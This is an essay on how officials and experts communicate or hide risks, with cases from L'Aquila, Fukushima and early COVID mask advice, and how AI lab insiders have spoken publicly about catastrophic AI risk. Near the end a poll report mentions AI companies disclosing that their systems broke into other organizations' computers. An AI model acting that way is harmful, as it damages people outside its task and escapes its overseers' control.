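In 2003 Jeff Engel, North Carolina's state epidemiologist, told reporters that fear was an appropriate response to a rare but deadly disease carried by mosquitoes. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent. Sandman and Lanard rightly cite this as preparedness rather than panic, though it also shows that a successful warning can cause a store to run out of supplies. They accept that saying nothing can be reasonable if the danger is small or the public has no role. They object to officials who want people's help but won't tell them why it is needed.

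### What the people of L'Aquila heard

Many families in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, traditionally left their old stone houses after a strong tremor and spent the night outdoors. By late March 2009 the city had felt small tremors for months, and a technician named Giampaolo Giuliani was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent a commission of experts to meet in the city. In a telephone call that police recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people.

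Bernardo De Bernardinis, his deputy, gave a television interview just before the commission met on March 31. He said there was no danger and the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. This was bad physics, because the strongest tremor so far had been about magnitude 4, and it takes roughly 2,800 of those to release as much energy as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

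On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. The earth science magazine Eos reported that the seven were accused of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the population. The charge concerned 29 of the dead, who, prosecutors said, had stayed indoors because of these reassurances. Thousands of scientists abroad protested, correctly, that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the seven were not charged with failing to predict one.

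In 2012 the trial judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. His 943-page written reasons, according to Physics World, blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, and that the prosecutor complained this put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his department. On November 20, 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed that the six were innocent, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute, where two of them had worked. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*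 (2015)).

The courts eventually distinguished the experts who gave advice from the official who turned it into a promise. That seems fairer than the first verdict, and the threat of prison might well lead scientists to stay silent or to raise the alarm at every tremor. But the experts were best placed to correct De Bernardinis, and the town heard no correction from them. They could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely that week but more likely than usual, and that families who normally slept outside after a tremor should keep doing so, even though it would mean a few uncomfortable nights.

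### Radiation forecasts and a forbidden word

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted over the next few days. The government had a computer system called SPEEDI that forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. It normally used measurements of how much the reactors were releasing, but the instruments for this had failed. Operators ran it anyway with an assumed release. The resulting forecasts could show the plume's likely direction but not how dangerous it was.

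Thousands of people from the town of Namie fled to the Tsushima district, about 30 kilometers northwest of the plant. On March 15 the wind carried the worst of the contamination toward Tsushima. The government had given SPEEDI forecasts to the American military on March 14, but it didn't publish any until March 23, and it released most of them weeks later. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, explained in May that officials had feared a panic. Namie's mayor compared withholding the forecasts to murder.

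A Japanese government committee thought the forecasts could have guided people away from the plume, but a parliamentary commission thought they were too unreliable to base the first evacuation orders on. Caution about evacuating people was also reasonable, since dozens of elderly patients died during or soon after rushed moves from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation from the accident. None of this justifies withholding from Namie's mayor a map that the American military had, because the town's residents were leaving anyway and needed to know which way to go.

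The plant's owner, TEPCO, also avoided the word "meltdown." A spokesman for the nuclear regulator said on March 12 that fuel might be melting, and the agency soon replaced him. TEPCO spoke of "core damage" until May, when it acknowledged that the fuel had melted. In 2016 the company admitted that its manual had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of the core, and that its staff could have declared one within about three days. A panel that TEPCO had appointed then reported that the company's president had told an executive not to use the word, apparently believing that the prime minister's office wanted this. Naoto Kan, the prime minister at the time, denied giving such an instruction, and the panel had not interviewed him.

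TEPCO published many of its measurements, and a nuclear engineer could have used them to work out what had happened, but most people near the plant could not and had no reason to think that "core damage" meant melted fuel. Each statement was literally true, but TEPCO concealed what had happened through selective emphasis.

### Advice against masks

On February 29, 2020, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public from the new coronavirus, but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On March 8 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, said in a television interview that there was no reason to walk around with a mask. On April 3 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised people to wear cloth face coverings in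 public.

Officials later gave two reasons for their early advice. Fauci said in June 2020 that health officials had worried about a severe shortage of masks for medical staff. He and Adams also said the evidence had changed, since scientists had learned how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Both reasons had merit. One box of 50 masks for each of the roughly 128 million households in the United States would have required 6.4 billion masks. The evidence that masks protected the public was weak at the time, and a large trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting surgical masks in villages reduced symptomatic infections by only about a tenth.

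Officials were wrong to say flatly that masks didn't work for the public when they knew only that the evidence was thin. Readers could also see that the claim fitted badly with the plea to save masks for nurses. Officials could have reconciled the two honestly by explaining that a mask does more good on a nurse, who spends all day with infected patients and knows how to fit one, and by suggesting a scarf to everyone else. Changing advice when the evidence changes is not concealment, though, and Adams had mentioned the shortage from the start.

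Many shops had sold out of masks even though officials advised against buying them, so the fear of hoarding was better founded than most official fears of panic. Critics often blame the reversal of that advice for later distrust of health officials, but nobody can isolate its effect because so much else happened in 2020.

### Why organizations hide risks

Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette compared some 25 disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in their book *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016). They found many causes of concealment, and several of them have little to do with what anyone thinks of the public:

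| Cause | Example | Contempt for the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term targets | Thiokol's managers wanted to satisfy NASA, a major customer | No; the public hardly enters into it |
| A "no bad news" culture | The engineers' objections to launching *Challenger* never reached NASA's senior officials | No, though managers may feel contempt for their own staff |
| National security | The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from Germany | Not in itself, since the aim is to keep an enemy from learning the facts |
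| Fear of blame or lawsuits | A company hides a defect from customers who could sue | No; the company expects people to understand the defect all too well |
| Fear of panic | Japanese officials held back the radiation forecasts | Often, if officials assume people are irrational without evidence |

Chernov and Sornette chose disasters in which people had hidden information, so their comparison can't show how often the same pressures exist in organizations that never have a disaster. Nearly every company has short-term targets, for example. Their list of pressures is still useful for designing a remedy, because teaching managers to respect the public won't help if they are hiding a fault from their own head office.

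The reason an official gives for withholding information may not be the real one. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked playing the coronavirus down because he didn't want "to create a panic." He was also running for re-election in a good economy. Fear of panic is a respectable excuse because it makes withholding facts seem kind to the public.

One way to check for contempt is to ask what would persuade the official to publish. An official who keeps a secret from an enemy can name a condition, such as the end of the war, but one who thinks the public is incapable of understanding will not accept anything the public does as a reason to tell it.

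### Warning about something that probably won't happen

Fear of blame can silence people who have no contempt for the public and no employer to protect. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) argued that scientists who warn of extreme risks face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. The evidence for such risks is usually scarce, so a warning requires speculation. He compared these scientists with those who kept working on cold fusion, the claim that nuclei can fuse near room temperature, after most physicists had rejected it. Price thought a scientific culture that punishes odd ideas is a poor guide when wrongly dismissing a warning could be catastrophic.

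In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues tested this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half were told that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. The named group rated their likelihood of giving the warning at an average of 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the anonymous group at 5.25.

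The vaccine was a bargain at $10 billion. A 5 percent chance of a virus that would kill two million people means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each life saved. But there was a 95 percent chance that the virus would never appear, and the expert would then seem to have wasted the money.

In another study, Caviola and colleagues kept the expected number of deaths about the same but varied the probability of disaster. Some people imagined a storm with a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99 percent chance of killing one million. People were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Local policymakers showed a similar preference in a study about lost revenue. In a survey of 500 AI researchers, respondents were more worried about being criticized for warning of an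 unlikely, severe danger from AI than of a likely, moderate one.

These decisions were hypothetical, and a difference of 0.69 points is moderate. People may be braver or more timid when their own careers are at stake. But the fear does seem realistic. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning was less justified if the danger never appeared, even though the person who gave it could not have known it wouldn't.

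They suggested letting experts warn anonymously, while publishing each expert's field and type of employer. Anonymity would help protect experts from blame but hide what they stand to gain, though the published details would reveal some of that. Experts willing to be named can protect themselves by stating the odds. In another of the studies, people put less blame on someone whose warning proved wrong if she had said beforehand that the danger was unlikely.

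### What openness does to trust

Officials also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

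Trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a vague sentence about the uncertainty. The gap between the first two was small enough to be chance. Combining the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

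In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Even this very wide range did not significantly reduce their trust. But few people worry about the margin of error in an unemployment figure. Neighbors of the chemical plant might react more strongly to hearing that its yearly chance of disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, studied how openness about a vaccine affects people when the subject frightens them. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They read descriptions of a vaccine that were either vague or open about its good or bad features. Openness about the drawbacks made people less willing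 to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Officials are right to fear that candor will deter some people from getting vaccinated, and an unvaccinated person may die of the disease. But reassurance did not persuade those people either, so officials who used it would have lost trust without any benefit. Officials with good news could still report it clearly.

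In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. tested how telling people about uncertainty affects their trust, using 2,165 participants and an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Giving a range for the vaccine's safety and effectiveness at the start did not reduce people's belief in the figures or their intention to take it. When the results then turned out worse than expected but within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who had not.

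*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, which offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Almost 35 percent said that scientists' and politicians' statements about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of those people felt that key information had been missing. However, people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and some respondents may have been skeptical before they heard the statements.

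Officials can also express too much uncertainty. In 2025 the CDC changed its website, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism, to suggest that a link could not be ruled out. In a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, researchers showed some of them either the old version or the new one. People who read the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the agency less (University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026)). The evidence against a link was strong, so the new text misinformed people just as false reassurance does. Officials can guard against this better by giving a range than by using a phrase such as "cannot be ruled out," because a range commits them to saying how much doubt remains.

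### When withholding is defensible, and for how long

Withholding information about a risk is easiest to defend when the details would help somebody cause the harm, as with the design of a weapon, or when the announcement would cause it, as with a bank that needs a weekend to arrange a loan. It is much harder to defend when the people at risk could use the information to protect themselves, because secrecy then exposes them to harm they might have avoided. Embarrassment and a general fear of panic are not good enough reasons. An official who fears panic should be able to describe what people would do if they were told and why that would be worse than what they will do if they are not.

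Even a good reason stops applying when circumstances change, as the Manhattan Project's main one did when Germany surrendered. The need to save masks for nurses justified asking the public not to buy medical masks during the shortage, but it never justified claiming that masks didn't work. Officials could have recommended cloth masks from the first day. At Fukushima, forecasters might reasonably have taken a few hours to check a map and write a plain warning about its limits, but the government didn't publish a map until eight days after the worst of the plume had passed over Tsushima.

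De Bernardinis had no secret to protect. He could have declined the interview or said he would wait for the commission to meet. People can still take their own precautions when an official openly refuses to tell them something, as Lippmann described, but a promise of safety persuades them to stop.

People who keep a secret are badly placed to decide when to release it, because its release would usually embarrass them. They could record the reason for secrecy and an expiry date at the start, and give the file to someone outside the organization who has the power to release it. The AEC did neither with the Brookhaven study, which it kept hidden for eight years after Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act.

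## What AI insiders have told the public, 2015–2026

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that said it wanted AI to benefit everyone. In 2024 one of its founders, Elon Musk, sued it for abandoning that mission, and the dispute made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Each side had reason to release the emails that helped its case, so the collection is selective, but it is first-hand evidence of what these insiders told each other.

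### Open for the time being

In May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since somebody was going to build it, he preferred that Google not be first, and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI." Physicists on the original project had reasoned similarly about Germany. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. None of these plans gave the public a part in the decision. Musk did want the launch announcement to appeal to ordinary readers, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed."

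On January 2, 2016, Elon Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought giving AI away was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the danger was a "hard takeoff," in which an AI very quickly becomes far more capable. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He thought everyone should share the benefits, but it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes," and Musk answered "Yup."

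At the time, Musk and Altman were praising open AI in interviews. But when a Wired fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer saying that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He didn't mention recruitment. When OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a post defending itself against Musk, the quotation in the main text also stopped just before the words about recruitment. Both times, the company acknowledged that it might share less as AI advanced, but left out a business reason for sharing so much at first.

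The founders also had private doubts about each other. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator, and they also questioned Altman's motives. The public learned of these doubts seven years later through a lawsuit over a different issue.

### Withholding GPT-2

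OpenAI first made news for withholding its work in February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. The company said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today," conceded that some other researchers could build their own copies, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

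Press coverage was less hedged. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the company to publish the model, described a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release." VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported critics' objection that nobody outside the company could verify the results without the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that AI research could not continue for long unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release but agreed with both critics and defenders that misuse was a serious question, and said that judging it required people from several fields who knew their history. Lippmann would have agreed,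 since skill at building language models doesn't make someone an expert on propaganda.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it let four outside research groups, including a center on terrorism and extremism, study the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. Some people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought the publicity around the announcement had prompted the discussion. The researchers could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Their finding doesn't settle whether the delay was necessary, because they would have found little misuse whether the model was fairly harmless or the delay had worked.

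Secrecy was failing by then anyway. Students at Brown University published a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced he would publish his own copy, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI had told people what it was withholding, why, and when it would reconsider. This was close to the "frank refusal to tell" that Lippmann thought harmless, and far better than the AEC's denial that the Brookhaven study existed. But nobody outside OpenAI could overrule it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Such a board could control access only if the developer kept the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned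 to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

### Whether tactical silence is lying

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, signed the statement but not the letter. The statement recommended no specific action, so a reader could take it as a reason to stop these companies or to put the most careful one in charge.

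That October Leahy, who was by then running an AI company called Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked other people in AI safety in a post called *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*. They wrote that many of these people privately believed a saner world would already have stopped work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that continuing carried more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people argued for milder measures in public because they expected to lose influence if they voiced extreme opinions. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because it predictably misled listeners.

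Leahy and Alfour said that people who privately wanted AI development to stop were making them look like extremists by publicly supporting milder measures. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards fall short. They thought these people were presenting such policies as a sensible middle way. Suppose, similarly, that an engineer thinks a chemical plant should close but expects the council to ignore anyone who says so, so she testifies only that a new valve would make the plant safer. The councillors reasonably conclude that she would consider the plant acceptable with the valve. Most people would say she misled the council rather than lied to it, but the councillors end up with the same false belief either way. Her testimony also makes a colleague who does call for closure look like an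 extremist.

The evidence for this was thin. Leahy and Alfour, who were campaigning for a stop to AI progress, wrote that many heads of AI companies would say in private that it should stop, but this was hearsay, and they didn't say who or when. The only person they accused by name of keeping silent was Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling. He answered that he had never hidden his views, and had often said the risk would be lower if everyone could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly.

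Other commenters disputed that the belief was as common as Leahy and Alfour claimed. One put the chance of catastrophe at about 35 percent, but thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce it to less than 5 percent. Someone with these views can support such policies sincerely. A colleague of Christiano's objected to accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence, because nobody can argue usefully with someone they have decided not to believe. Another commenter, who had defended scaling policies, said he would gladly press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but he saw no great need to make everyone say so in public.

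Eli Tyre agreed with most of the post but not with the word "lying." From conversations with people in AI policy, he thought many of them sincerely warned officials that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, but left out their greater worry, that AI itself might take over. The best-documented case in the thread was a 2023 Senate hearing, where a senator asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. Two played the risks down. The third, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said he didn't know. Some commenters thought he was dodging the question, and others thought he was being honest about the timing. Nobody in the thread could establish what Matheny believed, so the exchange can't show that he hid it.

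The accusers had their own problems with candor. ControlAI was sending a truck around Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano's estimates of catastrophe and a slogan against responsible scaling. The group's website was anonymous until, during the dispute, it named a Conjecture employee as the campaign's director. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue published soon afterwards, a former Conjecture employee said the company often left things out knowing this would mislead people. The other speaker said Alfour had pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI from a web forum because they would harm diplomacy with the company. The former employee had heard a different version from Conjecture. These charges, even if true, don't refute the argument about silence.

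### What departing employees had signed

Contracts kept some insiders silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and not to reveal that they had promised. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he thought refusing would cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

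Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he had not known about the threat to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises to stay quiet. It may never have needed to carry out the threat, because the threat alone could keep people quiet. For years, therefore, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed such a promise.

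On June 4 thirteen current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many risks from AI broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Companies should not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks.
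- Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Current and former employees should be free to criticize openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not punish employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. It didn't say in the reply whether it would accept the four commitments. When a company runs its own hotline, it decides what happens to a warning, as Thiokol's managers did the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

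### Speaking from inside a lab

Speaking out isn't easy even for people who aren't bound by a contract. In 2025 Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that safety researchers at AI labs who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. The comments under the post are unusually useful because people who worked at the labs answered for themselves.

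Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had signed "A Right to Warn," didn't think a ban was politically possible and declined to call for one. He expected that calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company, because senior people might see safety researchers as troublemakers. He doubted that anyone would lose their job over a single remark and thought it more likely that the company would stop letting that researcher talk to the media. He said listeners should assume that anyone speaking publicly for a large company "will not be fully speaking their mind," and he admitted that people who heard him on a recent podcast might draw some wrong conclusions.

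Nate Soares, who had co-written a book calling for a worldwide halt, answered that researchers who kept quiet on these terms were "misleading the Earth." He argued that policymakers look to the labs for signs of danger and take researchers' calm as evidence that things are under control. If a lab would not let a researcher say in passing that the race was crazy, he thought the researcher should leave and explain why.

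Nanda was entitled to disagree about a ban, and it is normal in most jobs to say less than you think. But most companies aren't doing something that might kill everyone and citing their safety staff's work as a reason to be allowed to continue. If the staff's public calm is part of the case for letting a company proceed, the public needs to know that the company chooses which of them may speak.

An Anthropic employee who worked on making its models more capable was blunter, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and saying there was little penalty for expressing this view inside the company. One commenter opposed a ban or pause but wanted employees at OpenAI and other labs to feel free to call for one. Another, who worked at OpenAI, thought AI was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades and also opposed a pause, but would happily support banning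 dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone could build it. A former OpenAI researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although in hindsight he could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. These people chose to comment, so we can't infer from their views what most lab employees think.

### Reasons for saying less

The best-documented reason for withholding information is that it might help someone cause harm. OpenAI gave this reason publicly for GPT-2, and Sutskever had given it privately three years earlier. It justifies withholding a model or a method, but not an opinion about how dangerous the work is, since nobody can build a weapon from a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction.

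Companies also keep secrets from rivals. In 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape." It is hard for outsiders to separate the two reasons, because a company that wants to hide its methods from competitors can always say it is trying to prevent criminals from using them.

The evidence on whether people lose credibility by raising the risk of extinction from AI is mixed. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one speaker had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they raised it, but the speaker gave this anecdote little weight. The fear of losing credibility seems real, judging by Caviola and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

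Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has worked in the Trump administration, described a milder form of the same caution on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He took up the subject partly to defend open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run) because he feared that a few AI companies would become too powerful. In public he mostly wrote that open-source AI was good for innovation, because he wanted arguments that suited "the like locally optimal discursive environment." He believed those arguments too, but a reader who refuted them would not have changed his mind or known why. Ball could have avoided this by stating his main reason in one sentence, even if he spent longer on the other arguments.

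Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argued that most lay people and policymakers have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, so people who worry about credibility are wrong to think they must persuade a skeptical public. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen. By his count, ControlAI, whose strategy he devised, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 backed its campaign for binding rules. These are a campaigner's own figures, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more sympathetic than the rest. The figures are still evidence against the experts' warning, but they don't show that the briefings would have worked before ChatGPT and the statements of 2023 made the subject respectable.

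Alfour's argument resembles the deficit model, except that he expects information to alarm people rather than reassure them. It has the same weakness if he assumes that everyone who learns the facts will agree with him. But people can't have rejected an argument they have never heard, so he has a good reason to tell them.

Fear of losing access has better support, because Nanda described it first-hand. But he was predicting how a large company would react, and did not say that his employer had punished anyone.

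Some insiders fear that warnings will speed up the race, because a government that hears AI could be immensely powerful may want to get it first. One speaker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* leaned towards keeping quiet for this reason. The emails about OpenAI's founding give this fear some support, since Altman and Musk took the danger seriously and responded by starting another competitor.

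Few insiders have said outright that the public cannot judge. The same speaker came close, worrying that if the public were involved, the conversation would become too crowded for anyone to deal with extinction. The speaker compared excluding the public to leaving people out of a project because you don't expect them to contribute. That is understandable for an ordinary project, but here the people left out are among those who might die.

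Alarming the public can have bad effects. After a violent attack motivated by writing about AI doom, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that technical insiders had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into political action. One attacker is weak evidence of how the public would respond to a warning, but the suggestion is still useful to insiders who do speak out, because frightened people need something lawful and effective to do.

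### Louder than the officials

In the nuclear disputes, officials and companies reassured the public while outsiders such as David Pesonen raised the alarm. With AI, many insiders now warn more loudly than officials do. But a company that says its product could endanger humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, so outsiders now can't easily tell whether the company is warning them or advertising, especially when it keeps building the product.

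A warning is more convincing when the person giving it sacrifices something. In 2026 employees of AI companies addressed the speed of AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," but signing a joint letter exposes each person less than speaking alone. Jacob Coxon went further in September, resigning from Anthropic before his equity vested, according to NDTV. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ..." Sharma and Monalisa report in The Indian Express. Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said.

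Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant it but weaker evidence that he was right, since other insiders with similar access disagree. His colleagues' support makes it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. If an engineer quit the chemical plant and called it reckless, residents would want to see the valve records, and they would need someone with the power to demand them. Sharma and Monalisa make a similar point about AI, arguing that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something is wrong.

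## What the public thinks about AI risk and how it has been consulted, 2023–2026

Many AI insiders who kept quiet were guessing how the public and politicians would react to a warning. Frequent polling about AI since 2023 has left less need to guess. Most Americans are already worried about AI, but it is harder to tell what they want done, because their answers depend heavily on the choices pollsters give them.

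### Where experts and the public agree

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked the American public and AI experts many of the same questions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts. They found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences dealt with ethics or policy, so not all of the experts build AI.

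| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more that regulation will be too weak than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |
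| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were much more hopeful about AI, but they trusted the companies developing it hardly more than the public did. This counts against the idea that people distrust AI companies because they don't understand the technology. The experts' trust also varied with where they worked, much as scientists' views of nuclear waste had. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 percent of those in business.

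Some of the gaps in the table may not be disagreements, because a cashier who expects AI to harm her and a researcher who expects it to benefit him could both be right. The experts were also divided, with 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expecting AI to be good for the country. The public was less worried than the experts about some things. About a third of the public expected AI to reduce truck drivers' jobs, compared with 62 percent of the experts.

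### Slow down, but don't stop

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, just after several AI companies had disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly."

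CBS News and the polling firm YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults the week before, from September 16 to 18. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the country needed AI to stay competitive and had to develop it faster than China, and they also hoped for medical discoveries.

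In a third poll that month, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 percent of adults wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 14 percent favored the current pace and 5 percent wanted companies to go faster, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

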